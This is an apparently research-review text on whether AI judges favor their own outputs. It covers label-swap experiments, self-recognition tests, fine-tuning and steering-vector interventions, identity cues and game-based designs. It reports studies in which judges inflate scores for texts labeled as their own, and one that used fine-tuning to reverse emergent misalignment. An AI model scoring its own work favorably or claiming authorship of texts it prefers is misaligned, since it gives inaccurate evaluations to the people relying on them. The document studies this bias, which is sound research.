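A judge who is one unit stricter needs a text one unit better to give the same scores. Each step on the scale has its own threshold, so the model, unlike an average of scores, doesn't assume that moving from 3 to 4 is as hard as moving from 6 to 7. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the items or the judges, not as a reason to change the model.

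In their basic form, both models assume that judges differ only by a constant. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), newer versions relax the assumption that all raters are equally consistent. That assumption matters a great deal for the story constraints.

### How the self-preference disappeared

With all ten judges in the model, the estimated self-preference was 0.181 points (interval 0.13 to 0.23). Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every dimension, so they barely distinguished good selections from bad ones. Without these two, the estimate fell to 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

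With ten judges, the controls for severity and quality did not change the average gap, although Chae and colleagues credit them as well as the exclusion. Every model was both a selector and a judge, so each one's quality and severity affected the own and rival scores equally and canceled out. The plain average of the ten raw gaps is 0.18, the same as the controlled estimate.

The controls start to matter once Llama and Mistral are removed as judges. The remaining eight judges still scored their own selections 0.23 points above their rivals', on a plain average, and in the model, quality accounts for all of that gap. Llama and Mistral still supply two of each judge's nine rivals. If those two explain the whole gap, the eight judges must have scored Llama's and Mistral's selections about one point below the rest (2/9 × 1.03 = 0.23).

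Llama and Mistral apparently made weak selections and then, as judges, gave nearly everything the same score, including their own selections. A statistical model that treats all judges as equally discerning predicts that they will score their own weak selections lower. When they don't, the model estimates a self-preference of roughly a point for each. That estimate is false because they scored everyone just as generously, so excluding them was right. The exclusion criterion was also based on the spread of their scores, not on the result.

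The estimate near zero is an average across the ten judges. When Chae and colleagues let the degree of self-preference differ by judge as a check, the average stayed at 0.181, but its interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. Self-preference varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some judges may well favor their own selections while others undervalue theirs.

### The labels and the four cell means

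In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Each label was true half the time. For each judge, they picked 40 pairs, each made up of one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge had scored the two about equally in the blind experiment, with averages at most 0.25 points apart and scores on any dimension at most 1 point apart. The judge then scored the selections one at a time, three times under each label, which gave 4,800 ratings across all judges.

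| Selection made by | Labeled "your own" | Labeled "another language model" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |
| Authorship effect | 0.01 | 0.02 | |

The label was worth about 0.43 points and true authorship about 0.02. The interaction is 0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01, so the label worked equally well whether it was true or false. The regression for this experiment has the same structure:

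> score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual + β_LA × (label × actual) + judge + selection + error

"Label" is 1 for "your own", and "actual" is 1 if the judge really made the selection. The constant β₀ = 4.48 is the value of the cell where both are 0. The label adds β_L = 0.43, true authorship adds β_A = 0.02, and β_LA = −0.01 applies only when both are 1. The top left cell is the sum of all four, 4.48 + 0.43 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 4.92.

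With this coding, β_L is the label effect on other models' selections only, although Chae and colleagues call it the main effect. The true main effect is the average of 0.42 and 0.43, but the distinction makes no difference here because the interaction is almost zero. In the invented example at the start, the main effect would be 0.5, but the same coefficient would be 0.2 or 0.8, depending on which author the analyst coded as 0. A regression table with an interaction term is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coding.

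All ten judges scored selections higher when labeled "your own" than when labeled "another language model". The gap ranged from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It averaged 0.43, with an interval of about 0.31 to 0.55 when the ten are treated as a sample from a larger group of judges, so the result doesn't depend on a few of them.

Compared with the blind scores, the label "your own" raised the average by about 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered it by about 0.28. Six judges showed both shifts. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the rise, GPT-5.5 showed only the drop, and Llama gave lower scores under both labels. The rise and drop are less certain than the gap between the two labels, because the labeled prompt also included a statement that the selector had considered these constraints the most useful for a story.

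### What matching on the judge's own scores hides

Matching selections on a judge's own blind scores nearly guarantees a small authorship effect, so the observed 0.02 is not evidence that judges score selections the same regardless of who made them. Suppose a judge adds a full point to its own selections. Matching will pair one of its own that deserves a 4 with a rival's that deserves a 5, since both received a 5. When the judge scores them again under the same label, they will again receive equal scores, which hides the preference.

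Chae and colleagues correctly describe the near-zero effect as a check that the matching worked. Only the blind experiment, which used all the selections, gives evidence about true authorship. To measure authorship and label together, an experimenter could match on the average score from the other nine judges, or skip the matching and control for quality in the regression.

This objection doesn't undermine the interaction result. Matching makes the blind scores equal but doesn't constrain how a judge reacts to a label, so the label could still have had a larger effect on selections that really were the judge's own. Any such difference was small. The interval for the interaction ran from −0.14 to 0.05 on originality and from −0.12 to 0.08 on dimensionality, compared with label effects of 0.53 and 0.57.

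Chae and colleagues also take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, but habitual choices from a fixed list may not be the same as wording that is predictable to a model.

The experiment has no human selectors and no "human" label, so it tests self-preference, not AI favoritism. People could easily choose 20 constraints from the same pool. Adding their selections, and "a person" as a third label, would cross human authorship with the labels while keeping the wording of the constraints identical.

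### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled experiment on ordinary prose. The ten models each wrote three research proposals on each of three topics, 90 in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote every proposal in the same style. The judges scored them blind from 1 to 10, and the researchers formed 85 pairs of proposals with overall scores no more than 0.5 apart.

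| Dimension | Effect of the "your own" label | Effect of true authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | +0.011 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | −0.014 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | +0.019 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 (not significant) | +0.002 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | +0.125 |

No authorship effect or interaction was significant. The label effect on the overall score was about 2 percent of the scale's range, compared with 7 percent for the story constraints. Judges may rely less on a label when they have a full proposal to assess, but the tasks also differ in scale and topic.

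The label lowered feasibility scores but raised novelty and excitement scores. The judge may expect more novel ideas to be harder to carry out, which would explain the lower feasibility scores without any harshness toward its own work. An overall score alone would have hidden this difference, and feasibility scores alone would have suggested a bias against the judge's own proposals.

The same matching limits what the authorship column can show. Haiku rewrote every proposal, which avoids the uneven comparison that comes from rewriting only one side, but the common style is that of a Claude model, and Claude Opus 4.7 was among the judges.

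### How many scores an effect needs

The number of scores needed to detect an effect depends on four quantities:

> N = k × σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

N is the number of scores per condition, σ is the standard deviation of single scores and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The z values are 1.96 for the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 1.28 for 90 percent power, the chance of detecting a real effect of size Δ. The factor k is the sum of the squared weights that the comparison gives to the conditions. A comparison of two conditions gives them weights of 1 and −1, so k is 2.

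Popov used this formula with Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.536, which came from a pilot. The part that doesn't depend on k is 0.536² × 3.24² / 0.1², or about 302.

| Comparison of filenames | k | Scores per filename | Runs per document, with four documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI names against one person's name and the plain filename | 3 × (1/3)² + 2 × (1/2)² = 0.83 | 252 | 63 |
| One name against the average of two others | 1 + 2 × (1/2)² = 1.5 | 453 | 114 |
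| One name against another | 2 | 604 | 151 |

Popov ran 152, enough for the most demanding comparison.

Under the same formula, interactions need larger samples than main effects because their cell weights are larger. In the eight-cell design, each cell has a weight of 1/4 for a main effect. A two-way interaction is a difference between differences, so the weights double to 1/2, and they double again to 1 for the three-way interaction. Popov's inputs give the following requirements.

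| Effect | k | Scores per cell | Scores in all eight cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 0.5 | 151 | 1,208 |
| Two-way interaction | 2 | 604 | 4,832 |
| Three-way interaction | 8 | 2,415 | 19,320 |

Detecting an interaction half that size would take four times as many scores. An experimenter with a limited budget could drop the three-way interaction and plan for the one or two interactions that matter most, usually those involving the label.

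### Why repeated runs do not replace more documents

The formula treats every score as independent, which is reasonable if the question is how a judge treats these four documents but understates the uncertainty for documents in general. With D documents, R runs per document and condition, and label effects that vary between documents with a standard deviation of τ,

> variance of the estimated label effect = (τ² + kσ²/R) / D

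More runs shrink only the second term, while more documents shrink both. In Popov's results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the effect of its own family's name, compared with its rivals' names, had a standard deviation of 0.60 across the four documents, and the published standard error implies that σ was about 0.40. Here are four ways to divide the same 608 scores per filename.

| Documents | Runs per document | Standard error |
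|---|---|---|
| 4 | 152 | 0.30 |
| 38 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 152 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 608 | 1 | 0.03 |

Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 380 documents at this level of variation, even with unlimited runs. That figure is uncertain because it is based on only four documents. In Popov's second experiment, which analyzed results by brief rather than by individual score, the same effect varied far less between texts, and about 20 briefs with 12 runs each would have been enough. Finding out which figure is closer for a new set of texts requires a small pilot on varied documents.

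*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated runs can narrow a confidence interval on programming problems, using 16 models, 99 problems and five runs per problem. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by at most 14 percent. Treating all 495 runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. Two or three runs are still useful because the researcher needs them to tell how much of the variation comes from the judge's own inconsistency. Repetition doesn't correct a judge's errors, though. In Sunkavalli's essay study, averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate.

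Texts can also be less independent than they look. If a model writes ten texts from each of ten briefs, those from the same brief will probably resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of texts per source (here, a brief) and ρ measures how similar texts from one source are, from 0 to 1. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that the score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. For software tasks drawn from a few code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, so the loss of precision was much smaller.

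Leysen and colleagues rightly treated the paper as the unit of analysis. They averaged two reviews of each version of a paper and ran a paired test across the 150 papers, so the extra reviews reduced noise without counting as extra papers. However, they acknowledge that they used only one wording for each level of AI use, and reviewers may have responded to the wording as much as to the level. Chae and colleagues also used one phrase per label. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wording as a source of variance alongside items and repeated runs, and the same reasoning supports writing several versions of each label.

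No statistical correction makes up for too few sources. Qiu tested a common correction, resampling whole sources to estimate uncertainty, on software tasks from only two repositories. The resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time, and never when the tasks came from a single repository.

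## Changing whether the judge recognizes its own work

In the story-constraint experiment, telling a judge that a selection was "your own" raised the selection's score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Without a label, a judge could react the same way only if it could tell from the text that it was the author. The recognition hypothesis is that judges favor their own outputs because they recognize them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* treats the two cases as one process, in which a judge takes a text to be its own either by inferring this or because of a label.

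If recognition causes the preference, raising the judge's ability to recognize its own texts should strengthen its preference for them, and lowering that ability should weaken it. An experimenter can test this by changing the judge and leaving the texts alone. Mahbub and Feng instead lowered recognition by substituting synonyms in the text, which also changed its style. Changing the judge avoids that problem but may alter more than its ability to recognize its own texts.

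There are three ways in which recognition and preference could go together:

> own text → recognition → higher score
>
> own text → familiar style or real quality → higher score
>
> high opinion of a text → claim to have written it

In the second route, the judge prefers the style it writes in, without needing to recognize its own work. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji compare this to a person who imitates an author they admire. In the third route, the judge cannot tell who wrote what and labels whichever text it prefers as its own.

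### Measuring recognition

In the paired test, the judge sees one text of its own and one by someone else and must pick its own. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and running each pair in both orders controls for position bias. In the single-text test, the judge sees one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. This is harder because the judge has nothing to compare the text with, and the result depends on how readily the judge says yes.

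*Know Thyself?* (2025) ran the single-text test on ten models and found that most were less accurate than the 90 percent a model would get by always answering no. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge can have some ability to recognize its own work and still score below 90 percent. For example, a judge that answers yes to 10 percent of its own texts and 2 percent of the others is five times as likely to answer yes to its own. Yet over 100 of its own texts and 900 by other models, it gives 10 + 882 right answers out of 1,000, or 89.2 percent. The ten models did badly on other measures too. They rarely answered yes, and when they had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did about as well as guessing.

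A better single-text measure is one that doesn't depend on the judge's overall tendency to say yes. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, counted how often Llama 3 8B gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human one. The rate ranged from 52 to 66 percent across four collections of texts, and the lowest rate was consistent with chance.

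They also found that a model can seem to recognize its own writing when it is relying on length. Llama's texts were usually longer than the human ones, and it used that as a clue. When they trimmed all texts to the same length, Llama could still distinguish its own texts from human ones, but it mostly lost the ability to distinguish them from other chat models' texts. It may then have been recognizing chat-model prose in general, which would lead it to favor AI text in general rather than its own.

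The third route is a serious problem for both tests. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models and confirmed that models tend to attribute the text they rate as better to themselves. They call this quality heuristic a dominant confound, and found that accuracy also depends heavily on the test format and the type of task that produced the texts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models likewise picked the answer they rated best, regardless of who wrote it. An experimenter can check for this by running the recognition test on pairs in which the judge's own text is worse by an outside standard, because a judge that relies on quality will then choose the wrong text.

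A model may also respond differently to its own text without being able to identify it as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of one. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Part of the effect comes from how unexpected each word is to the model, so this kind of recognition overlaps with the familiarity hypothesis.

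The same models could also say when someone else had written the start of their answer, but they did so through a different internal mechanism. A judge that says it didn't write a text may therefore still react to it as its own.

### The summarization experiments

The recognition hypothesis comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They took 1,000 news articles with human summaries from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail (CNN for short). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized every article and then acted as judges.

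Each judge saw its own summary paired with one by a person or another model. It answered one prompt about which summary it had written and another about which it preferred. Both scores are the average probability the judge gave its own summary across the two orders in which the pair was shown, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. It also had the strongest preference for them, at 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN, while the other two judges' preference scores were between 0.43 and 0.58.

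When asked about one summary at a time, GPT-4 almost never identified the summary as its own, even when it had written it. The other two judges made the opposite error, identifying summaries as their own when they had not written them.

Three models are too few to show a relationship, so Panickssery and colleagues used fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, to change how well models recognized their own work. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 2, 10 or 500 examples, and tested them on articles not used in the training. Across the resulting models, preference for their own summaries rose almost linearly with recognition.

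To check that fine-tuning in general didn't cause this, they also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. The table shows some of the GPT-3.5 results.

| Training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Own summary, on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
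| Own summary, on CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Longer summary, on CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| More vowels, on CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| More readable, on CNN | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Training on one collection carried over to the other, so GPT-3.5 learned more than the quirks of one set of summaries.

Llama 2's results are harder to use. Panickssery and colleagues say that both models exceeded 90 percent accuracy after training, but Llama 2 scored only 0.45 to 0.79 after 500 examples. Another of its scores can't be right. After training to always answer "1", it has a recognition score of 0.95 on CNN, but reversing the order changed its choice in 97.6 percent of pairs, and a judge that does this can't average much above 0.75.

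Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Proof would take tools for examining a model's internal mechanisms, which they believed did not yet exist. They offer two pieces of supporting evidence. The first addresses the possibility that training made the models write better summaries, which they would then rightly prefer. The judges gave the trained models' summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the originals, so the summaries had not improved. This rules out a change in quality due to training, but not the third route, in which a judge claims the summary it likes best as its own.

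The second piece of evidence is that the control models fall on the same line as the others, which was taken as a sign that fine-tuning did not create the relationship. But on CNN, the GPT-3.5 control trained to pick the longer summary picked its own 17 percent of the time when asked which it wrote and 19 percent when asked which it preferred. Its own summaries were probably shorter, and it seems to have kept choosing the longer one for both questions. The two prompts have the same layout and both ask for only "1" or "2", so a model could easily learn one rule for picking a summary and apply it to both. Any model that did this would fall on the line, including one trained to recognize its own summaries, even if recognition had no influence on its preference.

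Other results fit this explanation. After training on 500 XSUM examples, the correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence in its two answers on the same pair rose from 0.41 to 0.74 on XSUM and from 0.37 to 0.82 on CNN. Vowel training also changed recognition in the single-text test, where there is no second text to compare vowel counts with. GPT-3.5's recognition score for its own XSUM summaries against human ones rose from 0.58 to 0.74 after training on vowels in CNN summaries, and to 0.89 after training on recognition with CNN summaries. Training on a task other than recognition could therefore produce about half of the gain from recognition training.

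Panickssery and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They argue that if a judge recognizes its summaries by their length, then training it on length is a way of changing recognition, not a confounder. That argument is fair, but it means the controls can't count as evidence either way.

### The label swap and the re-analysis

They also swapped the labels, showing each summary with either its true source or the other summary's source in brackets. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries fell from 0.73 under true labels to 0.32 under reversed ones, so it then favored the other summary, which was labeled as GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN, GPT-4 still preferred its own summary under another author's name (0.89, against 0.94 under true labels), and Llama 2's preferences hardly changed on either dataset.

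The XSUM result shows that being told who wrote a text can matter as much as the text, but not that GPT-4 identifies the author when there is no label. On CNN, where GPT-4 had the strongest preference, something in the summaries outweighed the label. GPT-4 may have recognized its own writing, or it may have responded to style or quality.

The models may also have had little preference for their own summaries beyond what quality would explain. In the matched comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each chose their own losing summaries less often than they chose other models' losing summaries, on both CNN and XSUM. The newer models' summaries may have been better, but the result shows no sign of the excess preference that recognition was supposed to explain. Panickssery and colleagues had not controlled for quality, and say that doing so would have made their results more relevant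 to safety.

### What else fine-tuning changes

Newer work partly answers the objection about the shared prompt. St. Amand and colleagues found that training a model to recognize its own text in one test format can improve its recognition in others, and can also make it favor its own answers as a judge on AlpacaEval. A rule tied to one prompt would not carry over like this, but the training might have caused a general change in what the model treats as the right answer, since it rewards the model hundreds of times for choosing its own text.

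Fine-tuning for recognition can also change behavior unrelated to judging. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) started with models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Training them to recognize their own text reversed nearly all of the harm. But three other kinds of fine-tuning, including one on ordinary multiple-choice questions, did about as well, so the reversal didn't depend on recognition. Similarly, an experiment that trains a judge only for recognition and finds a change in preference can't show whether other training would have produced the same change.

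### Editing the judge's activations

A more targeted method changes the model's internal state while it runs. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. To build a steering vector, researchers record the activations in two situations and subtract one average from the other. They then add this vector, multiplied by some factor, to the activations while the model reads or writes. They can also remove whatever part of the activations points in the vector's direction.

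Ackerman and Panickssery built such a vector for authorship in Llama 3 8B. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had correctly told apart, and subtracted its average activations on the human texts from its average activations on its own. They then removed the components linked to answering "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and to words such as "I" and "he", so that the vector wouldn't just encode an answer.

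Adding the vector at the most effective layers made the model claim authorship of any text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship, in up to 100 percent of cases. The unsteered model attributed a news passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the vector added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the vector lowered the share of texts the model claimed to have written from about 50 percent to under 30 percent.

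However, these effects were the same for the model's own texts and other people's. The vector mostly controls how readily the model claims a text as its own and has much less effect on whether the model is right. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the vector from the activations for the texts themselves, the model became less confident in the correct answer in only 53 to 58 percent of trials (50 percent would mean no effect).

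They checked for side effects more carefully than most researchers do. They also asked the model an unrelated question, whether it recognized a person's name. Adding the vector at its most effective layer didn't change the answers, and subtracting a large multiple had a modest effect. Removing the vector had no effect on such tasks. So it isn't a general vector for agreeing or for answering "A". It does seem to encode more than authorship, since the texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. Training a chat model encourages roughly the first kind of text and discourages the second.

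The researchers' most useful method for testing the recognition hypothesis is coloring, in which they added the vector only to the model's activations for one text as it read, and not to those for its answer. The model then tended to say that it had written that text, even when it compared two texts and answered only "1" or "2". The experiment measured claims of authorship, not judgments of quality. A direct test of whether recognition drives preference would be to color one of two equally good texts by other authors and ask the model which is better. If it does, the model should choose the colored text more often, although the cheerful style that the vector also encodes could produce the same result.

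### Steering the verdict

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors on the preference itself. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better, and the study used those decisions to sort Llama's verdicts into three groups: wrongly choosing its own summary, rightly choosing its own, and rightly choosing GPT-3.5's.

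They built one kind of vector from the difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts, and another by searching for numbers that made the desired verdict more likely. They did this both with authorship hidden and with labels such as "your response". For comparison, they also tried a reminder about the bias in the prompt and fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model toward the panel's choices. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each intervention reversed. A good intervention would have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two.

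| Intervention | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's | Rightly chose its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | 49 | 8 | 11 |
| Difference vector, authors hidden | 97 | 23 | 87 |
| Difference vector, authors labeled | 97 | 20 | 93 |
| Searched vector, authors hidden | 97 | 50 | 47 |
| Searched vector, authors labeled | 23 | 83 | 78 |

The headline result of 97 percent is misleading on its own. A judge that always chose the rival's summary would score 100, 0 and 100 percent in the three groups, and the difference vectors come close to that. They made Llama reject its own summary whether it was worse or better. If each group had 100 verdicts, the difference vector with hidden authors would correct 97 and spoil 110, and the searched vector would correct 97 and spoil 97. Only the fine-tuning would correct more verdicts than it spoiled,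 49 against 19, but Barzdukas and colleagues describe training it on all the examples in the three groups, so the test may have included its training examples. The row for the reminder is hard to believe, because it shows the reminder reversing every right choice of Llama's own summary and none of the wrong ones.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are unstable on correct verdicts, and suggest that self-preference may not lie along a single direction. They also checked 283 of the panel's decisions by hand. People agreed with the panel on 80 percent of them overall, but on only 44 percent of the ones where the panel had judged Llama wrong to choose its own summary, which are the verdicts the vectors were meant to correct.

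The labeled prompt was also unusual in that it told the judge it had written one of the summaries and asked it to consider its "own writing preferences" when choosing. A judge that then favors its own summary is arguably following instructions.

Because these vectors come from the verdicts and not from authorship, they show that an experimenter can shift the preference, but not that recognition caused it.

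### Telling the judge who it is

The last intervention changes what the prompt says about the judge, without changing the texts or the model's weights or activations. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) came across it by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired its own name with the pleasant words almost every time. The preference disappeared when they used the model through its programming interface for developers.

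The ChatGPT website adds hidden instructions that begin by telling the model it is ChatGPT, and the programming interface doesn't. Without them, GPT-4o didn't seem to have a stable answer when asked what it was. When asked which version of Claude they were, both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash said Claude 2.0. Lehr and colleagues could therefore give the model an identity in one line, either its true one or a rival's. The percentages are the average share of words that GPT-4o sorted in GPT's favor, where 50 means no preference.

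| GPT-4o's instructions | GPT against Gemini (%) | GPT against Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 98 | 90 |
| Programming interface, no identity | 53 | 51 |
| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94 | 91 |
| Told that it is the rival | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferences also followed the assigned identity, but less completely. When told it was GPT, the model had no significant preference between the two names. Models from four more families gave similar results.

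The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model that Lehr and colleagues made up. Since no model could have learned anything good about Kingo, the preference must come from the assigned identity. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to create the preference, because telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often pushed it toward the other name.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models aren't just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. This is the weakest step in their argument, since a model playing ChatGPT can keep doing so while ignoring an instruction to be neutral, much as judges in other experiments ignored instructions to disregard authorship. Better evidence is that models with no assigned identity paired "me" with pleasant words and "not me" with unpleasant ones.

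Word association is very different from choosing between offers, so they also tested decisions. The models rated a job candidate who praised one AI model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the two, and a hospital chatbot. GPT-4o's ratings on a seven-point scale show the pattern. Each number is its rating of the GPT version minus its rating of the Gemini version.

| Rated item | Told it is ChatGPT | Told it is Gemini | Effect of identity |
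|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | +0.18 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Security software | +0.12 | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| Hospital chatbot | +0.15 | −0.55 | 0.70 |

The last column shows the interaction between the assigned identity and the version. It was statistically significant in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which covered two models. The shifts are small compared with the near-total reversals in word association, so the association task exaggerates how much a model's identity would sway a decision.

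### How an identity cue differs from a label

Instead of changing the label on a text, an experimenter can use an identity cue, which tells the judge that it is a particular model. This separates the effect of identity from brand reputation, which seemed to drive the choices among Saraf and colleagues' blog posts. For example, the experimenter can leave the name Claude on a text and tell the judge in one condition that it is Claude and in another that it is Gemini. Claude's reputation is the same in both conditions, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the table above, GPT-4o's ratings favored the Gemini chatbot by 0.2 points when averaged over both identities, and the effect of identity is separate from that preference.

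A label such as "GPT-4's summary" marks a text as the judge's own only if the judge has been told, or has learned, that it is GPT-4. Labeling the text "your own" avoids this problem. Panickssery and colleagues' labels named the source, and Lehr and colleagues' results suggest that some judges accessed through a programming interface wouldn't recognize the name as theirs. Researchers who use brand names as labels should therefore report exactly what information the prompt includes about the judge.

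The identity cue in Lehr and colleagues' experiments can't show whether a judge recognizes its own writing, because no judge evaluated text that a model had written. But the cue would be useful in a blind test of self-preference. If a judge that is told it is a rival model still favors its own unlabeled texts just as much, it probably prefers their style, because the false identity should have disrupted any response to authorship. If the preference shrinks, something about identity is involved.

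### What a sound intervention has to show

Changing the judge is informative about recognition only if recognition is what changes. To check this, researchers need to compare the change with an equally large one that is unrelated to recognition. For fine-tuning, they train a second copy of the judge on the same texts, for as long and in the same format, to answer another question, such as which summary mentions more people. For steering, they add a random vector of the same size. The recognition and preference tests should also use prompts that look different from each other and from the training prompts, since a shared format lets the judge answer both tests with one rule.

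The second requirement is that the judge's accuracy on pairs with a known winner stays the same. The experimenter should report this accuracy separately for pairs that the judge's own text deserved to win and pairs it deserved to lose. Barzdukas and colleagues' vectors would have looked excellent if they had reported accuracy only on pairs that the judge's own text deserved to lose.

The third is to measure the effect on texts that the judge didn't write. Suppose training for recognition raises the rate at which a judge picks its own text over a human one from 55 to 80 percent. If it also raises the rate for another model's text over a human one from 50 to 70 percent, then

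> effect specific to its own text = (80 − 55) − (70 − 50) = 5 points

Most of the 25-point rise would be a stronger preference for machine text in general. This is quite likely because Llama 3 8B has difficulty telling its own texts from those of other chat models. Pairs in which neither text is the judge's own help detect such general changes. If a judge chooses differently between these texts after being trained to recognize its own, its general preferences have changed, and its preference for its own texts could have changed with them.

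## Using the designs when the choice is a partner in a game

In games, AI agents also decide how to treat other players, such as whether to share money or keep an agreement. Each partner has a label, a true identity, a way of writing messages and a pattern of moves. The moves affect what both players earn, so behavior plays the role that quality plays in a text. An agent that shares more with an AI partner may favor AI, or it may be repaying a partner that shared first.

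A partner's true identity, like a text's true authorship, can affect the agent only through what the partner does and writes. If an experimenter fixes the partner's moves and messages, any remaining difference in how the agent treats the partner comes from the label.

A common test is the public goods game. In each round, the players receive points and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and the players split it equally, whatever each of them put in. With two players, 10 points per round and a factor of 1.6, a player who contributes c while the partner contributes p earns

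> payoff = (10 − c) + 1.6 × (c + p)/2 = 10 − 0.2c + 0.8p

Each point a player contributes reduces that player's earnings by 0.2 and raises the partner's by 0.8. Two players who contribute everything earn 16 each, and two who contribute nothing earn 10 each, but in any single round a player earns more by contributing less.

### Fixing the moves

The procedure adapts the label swap to games.

1. Write a script for the counterpart's moves, or replay moves recorded in an earlier game, and use it in every condition.
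2. Change only the label.
3. Write the counterpart's messages in two styles that make the same promises, and combine each style with each label.
4. Add a condition without messages.
5. Start every game in a new conversation and use several scripts, because a single script is as narrow a sample as a single document.

Putting the same model behind every label doesn't hold the moves constant. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of three opponents. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. The researchers described the opponents as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model, but GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The declared identity affected most of the measures of cooperation.

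The subjects were people, but the design works equally well with model agents, and it varies only the label. However, GPT-4 Turbo could adapt to each person's choices, so someone who started warily against a partner labeled "human" may have made the model less cooperative for the rest of the session. Each person also played with all three identities, which makes the purpose of the study easy to guess.

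Suppose an agent contributes a fixed amount plus b times its partner's last contribution, and a label adds d points. If the partner follows a script, the label raises the agent's contributions by d in every round. If the partner copies the agent's last move, the increase feeds back into the agent's next choice, and the effect grows toward d/(1 − b). With d = 0.5 and b = 0.6, it grows from 0.5 toward 1.25 points. Only the 0.5 measures the response to the label itself, though 1.25 may better predict what happens in a real encounter.

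A fixed sequence of moves can look strange, for example when the counterpart keeps contributing 8 points to an agent that gives nothing. A fixed rule, such as copying the agent's last move, looks more natural but lets the counterpart's moves differ between conditions. First-round contributions avoid the problem because the agent hasn't seen any moves yet.

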